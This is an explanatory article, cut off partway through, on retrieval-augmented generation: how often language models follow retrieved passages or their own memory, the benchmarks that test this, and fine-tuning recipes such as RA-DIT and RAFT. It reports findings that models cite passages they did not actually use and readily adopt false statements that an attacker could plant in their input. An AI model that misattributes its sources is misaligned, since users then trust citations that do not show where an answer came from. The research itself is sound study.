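# Fine-tuning language models on retrieved passages, and whether it makes them more faithful to those passages

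## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as being faithful to a passage?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search system finds passages and a language model writes the answer with those passages in its input. The passages may come from an encyclopedia, a company's manuals or the day's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name.

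Retrieval-augmented generation makes up for a weakness of language models, which is that the facts they learn in training can go out of date. A model stores a large number of facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This store is called parametric memory, and it doesn't change after training ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina, the football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended in 2025 has the old champions in its weights, so its closed-book answer, the one it gives when it sees no passage, will be out of date. If its input includes a report of the final, it has the information to answer correctly. There is a good deal of research on whether it will do so, and whether further training makes that more likely.

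Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the text a system retrieves from can update its answers without changing the model's weights. They asked their system who held each of 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different dates, accuracy fell to 12% for one mismatch and 4% for the other.

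### From question to prompt

The retriever selects the passages. In the system Lewis and colleagues built, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. One network turns each passage z into an embedding d(z), a second network turns the question x into an embedding q(x), and the retriever ranks passages by the inner product of the two, which is larger when they match better. The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and retrieved the five or ten highest-ranked chunks for each question during training. Other retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, score passages by the words they share with the question instead.

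The chosen passages then go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical layout: an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer, then the numbered and titled passages, then the question. The model writes its answer and cites its sources by number in brackets.

The model doesn't have to take its answer from the passages. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *SELF-RAG* that ordinary models aren't explicitly trained to follow the facts they receive, so their output may not match even a relevant passage. This can help when the passages lack the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, using clues in the text or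 its memory. But a model can also give an outdated answer when the passage contains the new one.

### What fine-tuning optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an already trained model on example inputs with target answers. It is usually called instruction tuning when the targets are good responses to instructions. Suppose Ruth Okafor, the chief executive of a shipping company called Norvale, handed over to Daniel Lind in March. A training example might consist of the question "Who runs Norvale?", a news report of the handover, and the target answer "Lind".

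Training lowers a quantity called the loss. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write it out for examples that include a passage. For a single example it is

L(θ) = − Σₖ log p(tₖ | i, c, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights, i for the instruction, c for the passage and tₖ for the k-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. Each term is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Suppose that "Lind" is one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, using natural logarithms; at 0.9 it is 0.11.

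The sum runs over the response tokens only, so the model conditions on the passage but isn't trained to predict it. Asai and colleagues also mask retrieved text when they compute the loss. Without the mask, training would raise the probability of the passage's wording too, which would teach the model that particular passage rather than how to use passages.

The formula also has no term for where an answer came from. A model that already gives "Lind" a probability of 0.9 from memory has a loss of 0.11 even if it doesn't use the report. What a model learns about passages from fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the examples the trainers choose.

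### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passage, and true if it matches the facts. Answers to the Norvale question can be faithful and true, faithful but false, unfaithful but true, or neither, depending on whether the retriever returns the news report or an old company page.

| | Answer follows the passage | Answer does not follow the passage |
|---|---|---|
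| **Passage right** (news report: Lind) | "Lind": faithful and true | "Okafor": unfaithful and false |
| **Passage wrong** (old page: Okafor) | "Okafor": faithful and false | "Lind": unfaithful and true |

The lower right cell requires a model with newer information than the passage, for instance one whose training data covered the handover. A made-up third name would be unfaithful and false in either row.

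The cases in the top row are the reason to train models to follow passages, but that training could do harm in those in the bottom row. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) sets opposite goals for the two: models should rely more on the passage when their memory is outdated or incorrect, and more on memory when the passage is irrelevant or misleading. Fouilhé and colleagues add a security concern, since an attacker may plant false statements in the input. But it is seldom clear from the prompt which row applies.

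Sometimes the request determines whether the model should rely on the passage or on its own knowledge, regardless of which is correct. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a prompt that asks for an answer based only on the document with one that asks the model to use its own knowledge. With the second prompt, an answer that departs from the document is what the user wanted. Faithfulness is therefore a goal for tasks in which the passage is meant to be the authority, as it usually is in RAG.

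### Conflict, irrelevance and agreement

Whether a passage is right is separate from how it relates to the model's memory. Suppose the model's training ended before March, so its memory holds Okafor.

The news report then creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage and the model's memory imply different answers. This is the informative case because the answer indicates which source the model used. "Lind" almost certainly came from the passage and "Okafor" from memory.

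An article about Norvale's new ferries that doesn't mention who runs the company is an irrelevant passage, even though it is on the right subject. The model can answer from memory, without support from the passage, or reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Tests often use irrelevant passages that are hard to dismiss. For a question about someone's occupation, *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) supplies unrelated text that is also about occupations. The same paper studies questions that require both the passage and the model's memory. If the passage gives a certain Z-man's birthplace as Earth and the question is what shape his home planet is, the model must add from memory that the Earth is round.

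With the old company page, passage and memory agree on Okafor, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage saying that someone loved playing the violin. A model has to read the passage to name the instrument if the person is an unknown Emmy, but could answer from memory if it is Einstein. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two sources either. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT recovered 40.4% of the reference answers with five passages in its prompt and 38.3% with none.

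Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a correct citation does not show that the model used the cited passage. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a passage that contains the word, which they call post-rationalisation. If the passage states that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct, and the output is identical to that of a model that read the passage first. For a citation to be faithful by their standard, the passage must support the statement and must also have had a causal effect on it.

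Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copied words can change which passage a model cites. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of each cited sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article on Ledger. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now contained the four words. The citation moved to the edited passage for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three datasets built from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth built from web pages. The experiment shows that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory, because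 the model may well have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

### Entity substitution

A tester can find out whether a model answers from the passage or from what it learned in training by making the two disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) devised an automatic way to do this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They start with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer, and use software to keep only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. They then replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage reports the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the edited version changes Germany to Taiwan. A model that still replies "Germany" has not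 followed this counterfactual passage.

The choice of substitute answer changes what the test measures. For a question about who meets people at the gates of heaven, the original answer is Saint Peter. The standard method, corpus substitution, replaces it with another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant. Replacing it with an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations, tests how the model responds to obvious nonsense. An alias such as Simon Peter doesn't conflict with the original answer, so it tests sensitivity to wording. Researchers can also choose substitutes by fame, measured in Wikipedia page views.

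The edited passages are sometimes awkward or inconsistent. When Longpre and colleagues graded samples by hand, they judged 84% of corpus substitutions fluent, against 98% of the originals. Goyal and colleagues note that the software misses some mentions of the old answer, which leaves a passage that contradicts itself. They avoided this by writing biographies of 500 real people to a fixed pattern, so that simple code could replace every mention. Even a complete swap leaves details around the name that fit the old answer, and Jeripity Venkata argues that models can detect the mismatch. When a model answers from memory on such a test, it may therefore be reacting partly to an implausible passage.

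A second difficulty is that the model must already have the fact in memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several small models hardly ever answered from memory when asked who wrote a book. The models seemed to be following the passage, but without one they could not name a single author. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly before the passage was edited. This is a weaker check than a closed-book test because the unedited passage contained the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) instead keeps the model from relying on memory by replacing familiar people and organisations with fictitious ones, while leaving the question and the steps of reasoning the same.

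### Counting the answers

On a set of conflict questions, every response is a passage answer, a memory answer or something else. P_c is the percentage of passage answers and P_o the percentage of memory answers (o for "original"). The memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, is the share of memory answers among those two groups:

M_R = P_o / (P_o + P_c)

Suppose a model answers 200 conflict questions and gives the passage answer 90 times, the memory answer 60 times and something else 50 times. Then P_c is 45%, P_o is 30%, and M_R is 30 / (30 + 45), or 40%. A second model might give 15 passage answers, 10 memory answers and 175 others. Its M_R is also 40%, although it followed the passage in only 7.5% of cases, so M_R should be reported with P_c. The "other" group can be large and can include odd answers. For example, after an edit that made "Chile" the meaning of "El Pollo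 Loco", one of Longpre's models translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

Context reliance is the share of knowledge conflicts in which the model follows the passage. It equals P_c when every test question is a real conflict. Papers differ in what they count as following. Goyal and colleagues check whether the passage's answer appears in the output. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also excludes responses that negate that answer or contain the original one. A response such as "The document has Taiwan, but the enemy was Germany" passes the first check and fails the second, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

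For longer answers with citations, Gao and colleagues defined two scores, both of which use a separate model to judge whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and follow from their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation counts as precise if its statement passes on recall and either its passage supports the statement alone or the other cited passages do not support the statement without it. For example, if a statement cites passages 2, 4 and 5 and needs both 4 and 5, but not 2, to support it, its recall is 1 and its citations score 0, 1 and 1 for precision.

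Both scores measure whether passages support an answer, so a closed-book answer can score perfectly if someone attaches the right passages afterwards. In practice, this is hard to do well. When Gao and colleagues matched passages to ChatGPT's closed-book answers, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model answered with five passages in its prompt.

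## How often do models answer from memory when the passage says otherwise?

In published tests, the share of cases in which models answer from memory despite a conflicting passage ranges from almost none to almost all. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, since the same model can score near either extreme. The rate depends on how coherent the passage is, how well known the fact is, what the prompt asks for and whether the answer from memory also appears in the passage. None of the models below were trained specifically to prefer passages to memory, though some were trained to answer questions from passages.

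### Edited passages and fluent ones

Longpre and colleagues, who introduced the entity-substitution test, found that some models often answer from memory. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage, then gave it passages with the answer swapped. A model trained on Natural Questions returned the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, up to 75%. Larger models did this more often. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the memorisation ratio was under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

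Whether the model had seen the answer during fine-tuning made a large difference. For one Natural Questions model, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions themselves and 27.1% on new questions that shared their answers, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Much of the apparent world knowledge was therefore recall of the fine-tuning examples. On familiar questions, the model also kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when the passage was made nonsensical by replacing a number or date with a name or place.

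Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached an apparently opposite result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, to answer questions from memory and write out the background to each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a rival answer. For example, if a model had named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the new passage might present Jeff Dean as the chief scientist instead. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, so the remaining answers were fairly firm. The model then had to choose between its original answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

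When the prompt contained two of these passages and none supporting the model's remembered answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works in the Wikidata database. The other seven models' ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, the ratio reached 44.9% for one small model, Vicuna-7B. Jeripity Venkata summarises the paper as showing that models follow fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time, which matches ChatGPT's PopQA result but does not hold across the study's models and datasets.

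Xie and colleagues also tried entity substitution on their own eight models, which often still answered from memory. So although the two papers used very different models, that isn't the main reason their results disagree. In one case, the edited sentence called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which everything around the swapped name still pointed to.

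The coherence of the passages may also explain part of the size effect. Llama-2-70B kept its memory answer more often than Llama-2-7B when the passages were edited, but with fluent passages the two had almost the same ratio (3.0% and 2.6%). Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. This can't fully explain the size effect in the T5 models, which was clearest on answers that had appeared in training.

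### ConFiQA

Researchers still often build these tests by editing passages, because editing lets them control exactly which fact changes. Bi and colleagues did this for ConFiQA, the benchmark they use to test their training method, Context-DPO. From Wikidata, they collected 30,295 three-part facts, or triples, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They chose subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would know the facts well. GPT-4 wrote a description of each subject that contained the fact. The researchers then replaced the last part of the triple, including its aliases and grammatical variants, wherever it occurred in the description.

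The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions:

- QA asks about a single fact, which the passage changes.
- MR (multi-hop reasoning) asks about a chain of two to four facts, one of which the passage changes.
- MC (multi-conflicts) uses the same kind of chain, but the passage changes every link.

One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, an English footballer, holds citizenship. The real answer is Charles III, since Moore's country is the United Kingdom. The passage says that Moore is American and that the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, so the faithful answer is Komšić. If the passage had changed only Moore's citizenship, as in MR, the faithful answer would have been the real American president.

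These were the results in December 2024, in percent:

| Model | QA: passage answer (P_c) | QA: memory answer (P_o) | MR: passage answer | MC: passage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5 | 25.6 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 55.3 | 29.0 | 43.0 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
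| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 | 48.3 | 17.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

Bi and colleagues conclude that models become more confident in their memory, and less faithful, as they become more advanced. The figures support this, but the strict scoring, which rejects any response containing the original answer, probably exaggerates the trend. If GPT-4o reported that the passage names Komšić and added that the king is in fact Charles III, the response would count as a memory answer, although a user might find it the most helpful one. GPT-4o never gave the passage answer alone, so its responses had room for such remarks. The benchmark's famous subjects, and its use of a false detail inside an otherwise accurate description, also favour memory, so its rates are best read as the high end for models of that period.

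### Famous facts and the wording of the prompt

Newer models nearly always accept a single false statement. Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions and put one sentence with a wrong answer before each, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film he didn't direct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. GPT-5.5 knew the right answer to only 62% of the questions beforehand, so some of the false sentences conflicted only weakly with its memory. But it also followed the false sentence on 98.7% of questions about the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. Of the five models tested, only Llama 4 Maverick clearly held on to some well-known facts, following the false sentence on 72.0% of those questions.

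The rates changed when the model answered first. In a second version of the test, the model gave its own answer in one turn of a conversation and was shown the false sentence in the next, with a remark that a new source disagreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model then switched to the false answer.

| Model | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 94.5 |
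| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

Fame made a difference of more than 20 percentage points for every model except Gemini. Telling GPT-5.5 its earlier answer within a single message did not help, and it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. An ordinary RAG prompt resembles the first version of the test, because the passages arrive before the model has answered. A chat assistant that answers from memory and searches only when the user objects is closer to the second version.

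Fouilhé and colleagues studied how fame and wording affect the rate of memory answers in 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt asserts that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the models answered from memory 24% of the time on average, ranging from 7% for company founders and headquarters to 58% for official languages. Larger models tended to give more memory answers, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and rate. In 17 of the 31 models, memory answers were also more common for better-known countries. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this pattern, possibly because models trained on so much text store even obscure facts firmly.

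The form of the question could matter more than all of this. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memory answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 points. A benchmark that uses only one template can therefore be misleading.

The same study supports the idea that coherent passages carry more weight. Replacing the one-line claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 points and typically by 19. But in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate of passage answers from 29% to 93%, even though the paragraph did not support the claim. In the newer Qwen3 and Ministral families, similar filler often lowered the rate, by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. Some of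 the fluent passage's apparent persuasiveness may therefore come from its length or position, at least in some models.

### What the prompt asks for

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts fixed and varied the task, which changed the source the model should use. They chose questions with more than one documented answer and asked each in several ways to find out which answer each model gave from memory. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, gave a plausible alternative or gave an absurd one. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was the pull of Mars and the absurd one was a dance party.

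There were five tasks:

| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question |
| Contextual knowledge | Answer from the passage only, with some inference |
| Parametric knowledge | Ignore the passage and answer from memory |
| Parametric and contextual knowledge | Give both answers and explain the conflict |
| RAG | Read two passages that disagree and report both answers |

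Conflict between the passage and a model's beliefs had little effect on copying. On the contextual task, all six models did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs, even though the prompt told them to set those beliefs aside. GPT-5.2 lost the most, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with it. It can therefore use its memory when it should follow the passage, and it also made the opposite mistake on the parametric task. Its accuracy there was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

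The 31-point loss in accuracy seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that all five of his models followed the document 100% of the time when told to use nothing else. The two studies' different materials probably explain this. His document was a single sentence that nearly repeated the question, so the task was close to copying, and Sun and colleagues also found little effect on that kind of task. Their contextual task required inference from longer passages. It was also multiple choice with four options, so some of the lost accuracy may come from models misreading strange text rather than answering from memory.

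Models differ more in how well they obey an instruction to use their own knowledge than one to follow the document. When Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models stay faithful to a passage even when it contradicts common sense. Its subtitle gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows. The benchmark has 4,992 pairs of questions and passages, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it. Some passages lack the answer, some contain documents that contradict one another, and some contradict common knowledge. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark paper, reports that models have particular trouble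 with the last kind and often answer from common sense instead.

A good FaithEval score doesn't always show that a model will follow a passage that contradicts its memory. *Thomson* (2026) uses 3,900 of the items, all with missing or inconsistent answers. The right response to these is to say "unknown" or point out the contradiction, which is a different skill from accepting a false premise. Passages without the answer can still reveal when a model relies on memory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a passage that contains the key information with one that lacks it, and a correct answer to the second suggests that the model supplied it from memory.

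### Real documents

Researchers or language models wrote the false claims in nearly all of these tests. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead looked for questions that the model got wrong and a real document answered correctly. They first asked questions from six datasets without supplying a document. They then discarded the questions the model had answered correctly, along with those where its answer didn't contradict the document, and asked the rest again with the document in the prompt. One model, for example, answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera.

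The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama-2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama-2-7B corrected its answer 77.0% of the time, kept it 1.6% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Misreading the document therefore seems to be a much bigger problem than relying on memory. The 1.6% is probably a little low, because an answer counted as kept only if it exactly matched the closed-book answer, and a reworded version would have counted as a different wrong answer.

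Kortukov and colleagues infer that the tendency of models to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem, which goes further than their data allow. Their test differs from the earlier ones in the quality of its documents, but it also involves weaker memories, because a model's wrong answers include many poor guesses. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, when the prompt reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer, the model abandoned wrong answers 83.0% of the time and right ones only 56.6% of the time. The other four models showed no clear difference. An outdated fact was right when the model learned it, and the training data may have repeated it thousands of times. The name of a former football champion is therefore more like the famous facts in ConFiQA than like a guess about Tesla's illness. The low rates are good evidence that models use documents to fill gaps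 in their knowledge, but weaker evidence that they use them to replace outdated facts.

The study also found that a model is more likely to keep its memory answer when that answer appears somewhere in the document. For example, a model answered "Beyoncé" when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined the show and Beyoncé was a guest. When Llama-2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the document 32% to 88% of the time, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts. To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers added the memory answer after the document under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the rate at which Llama-2-7B kept its answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. Blanking out the start of the memory answer in the original documents lowered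 the rates, but by less than two percentage points.

Giving a model separate passages for each side of a question raises the rate far more. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the model's memory answer and one supporting a rival answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0% and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. They call this confirmation bias, but a reader with no memory would choose each side about half the time, so the term fits GPT-4 and not ChatGPT. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama-2-7B chose the memory answer 33.3% of the time when its supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

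Search results often contain mixed evidence. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, had people read the top ten Google results for questions with a single factual answer. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. The study measured disagreement between passages, so it doesn't show how often one of the answers was also in a model's memory.

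*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) came closest to real conditions. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them passages from web searches. Human annotators marked whether each passage supports or refutes its claim. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or were insufficient, and edited datasets leave out such passages. When Llama 3.1 8B answered without seeing the passages, its answers conflicted with 58% of the supporting ones, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a dataset of one-line false statements.

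To measure how far a passage moves a model, Hagström and colleagues compare the probabilities of three verdicts (true, false and none) without and with the passage. If P₀ is the probability of a verdict without the passage and P₁ the probability with it, the change is

ΔP = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises, or (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls

The division expresses each change as a share of the largest possible change. The score for a passage, called ACU, is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two verdicts the passage doesn't support. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while "true" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "none" from 0.2 to 0.1. The changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the model moved all the way to the passage's verdict, and a negative score means it moved away from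 that verdict.

On the artificial datasets, scores were high for supporting passages and often negative for refuting ones. On DRUID, negative scores were rare, but supporting passages also had less influence. The artificial tests therefore made the two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, look both more resistant and more compliant than they were with real passages. No single property of a real passage, such as its readability or the words it shared with the claim, predicted its influence well. Its source was a better guide, since both models followed refuting passages more closely when they came from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suspect this is because fact-checkers write assertively and address the claim directly.

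## How is a model fine-tuned on retrieved passages, and what do the target answers teach it?

The usual way to train a model for RAG is to add retrieved passages to its fine-tuning examples and leave the rest of supervised fine-tuning unchanged. Retrievers make mistakes, so many of these passages lack the answer, and the trainers must choose a target answer for those cases. RA-DIT and RAFT, two influential recipes, mostly use the true answer as the target whether or not the passage contains it. This can raise benchmark scores, but it also trains the model to give answers that the passage doesn't support.

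### RA-DIT

In *RA-DIT* (retrieval-augmented dual instruction tuning), Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA models and their retriever in two separate steps. To train the model, they gathered 20 datasets of dialogue, question answering, reading comprehension, summarisation and step-by-step reasoning. The retriever searched 399 million chunks of text from Wikipedia and the web, and returned the best three for each question. They placed each chunk before the question in a separate example, making three examples per question. For summarisation tasks, and for questions that make sense only with a particular text, they kept the text supplied with the task.

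The loss again counts only the answer's tokens, now summed over questions and chunks:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | cᵢⱼ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th question, cᵢⱼ is the j-th chunk retrieved for it, and yᵢ is the target answer. The target has no index j, so it is the same whichever chunk comes before the question. If the chunk contains the answer, the model can lower its loss by reading it. If it doesn't, Lin and colleagues expect the model to learn to ignore the chunk and "lean into its parametric knowledge".

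After training, the system retrieves ten chunks for each question and the model answers from each one separately. The system then averages the probabilities of the answers, with more weight on the chunks that the retriever scored highly:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p_R(c | x) · p(y | c, x)

The weights p_R(c | x) are the retriever's scores, rescaled so that they add up to 1.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of both the training and the averaging. The question is how many people lived, in June 2016, in the coastal town where Australia's Oxley Highway ends, and the correct answer is 45,698. The table shows the top three chunks, with the answers from a model tuned on retrieved chunks and from one tuned conventionally, on the same datasets without retrieval. The probabilities are converted from the log-probabilities in the paper.

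| Chunk | Weight | Tuned on retrieved chunks | Tuned conventionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech about a different road | 0.25 | "10,000" (0.0007) | "I don't know" (0.54) |
| Page that gives the population | 0.15 | "45,698" (0.84) | "45,698" (0.68) |
| Travel article with another figure | 0.12 | "76,000" (0.008) | "76,000" (0.39) |

Multiplying probability by weight gives 45,698 a score of 0.125 with the model trained on retrieved chunks, and each wrong answer a score below 0.001. With the conventionally tuned model, "I don't know" scores 0.136 and 45,698 scores 0.103. Over all ten chunks, the final answers were also 45,698 for the first model and "I don't know" for the second. Both models had learned to answer "I don't know" from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable examples, but the one trained on retrieved chunks did so less often. Given a speech about a motorway, it made up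 a population instead. The guess did no harm because its probability was tiny and another chunk contained the answer. If no chunk had contained it, one of the guesses might have become the final answer.

In the other training step, Lin and colleagues taught the retriever to prefer chunks that help the model. For a training question x with answer y, each chunk receives the score

s(c) = exp(p(y | c, x) / τ) / Σ_c′ exp(p(y | c′, x) / τ)

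where the sum runs over the retrieved chunks. The constant τ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 with one chunk and 0.28 with another. If these are the only two chunks, they score 0.88 and 0.12. Training then adjusts the network that embeds questions so that the retriever's weights move closer to these scores. A chunk counts as helpful if it makes the target more likely, even if it doesn't state the answer.

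### Where the gains come from

With retrieval but no fine-tuning, and no worked examples in the prompt, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 45.1 on four tests: MMLU (exam questions), Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia) and ELI5 (requests for explanations). RA-DIT raised the average to 49.1, a gain of 4.0 points. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gain was only 0.7 points, from 51.1 to 51.8. Retrieval by itself made a bigger difference, raising the untuned model's average from 32.9 to 45.1 without examples and from 47.2 to 51.1 with five.

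To isolate the effect of tuning the model, Lin and colleagues kept the original retriever and compared three versions of LLaMA 65B. The scores are averages over six further tasks, including fact-checking and questions that require combining facts from several articles.

| Model | Zero-shot, no chunks | Zero-shot, ten chunks | Five-shot, ten chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.6 | 44.3 | 56.6 |
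| Tuned conventionally | 24.9 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Tuned on retrieved chunks | 29.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

With ten retrieved chunks and no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), a model trained on retrieved chunks beat a conventionally tuned one by 3.2 points. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model integrates retrieved text better. But it led by 4.1 points when neither model received any chunks, so at least part of its advantage doesn't come from reading passages. With five worked examples, the untuned model beat both tuned models. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the task requires, and tuning may largely teach the same thing when the prompt has no examples. In another five-shot comparison, over ten tasks, tuning the model alone added 0.1 points, and tuning the retriever as well raised the gain to 0.8.

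None of these tests gives the model a passage that contradicts its memory. Lin and colleagues say their model is faithful to the text it retrieves from. They cite a higher score on Natural Questions with an older copy of Wikipedia, closer in date to the dataset, than with a newer one (42.6 against 41.8), but that experiment used the untuned LLaMA. The paper therefore provides evidence that RA-DIT improves accuracy, especially without worked examples, but little evidence about faithfulness.

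*FedRAG* (2025), a paper on software for tuning RAG systems, includes a small experiment modelled on RA-DIT. Fine-tuning raised exact-match accuracy on one MMLU subject from 22.0% to 30.5%, averaged over two runs. The untuned system scored 17% in one run and 27% in the other, so the gain was smaller than the difference between those two scores.

### RAFT

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained models for a narrower situation, where the documents that the test questions are based on are already available during training. For example, a company might want a model to answer questions about its own manuals. The paper compares the method to studying for an open-book exam.

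Each training example contains a question, several documents and a target. In a fraction P of the examples, one document contains the answer (the "golden" document) and the others are distractors. The remaining examples contain only distractors:

Fraction P: question + golden document + distractors → A\*

Fraction 1 − P: question + distractors → A\*

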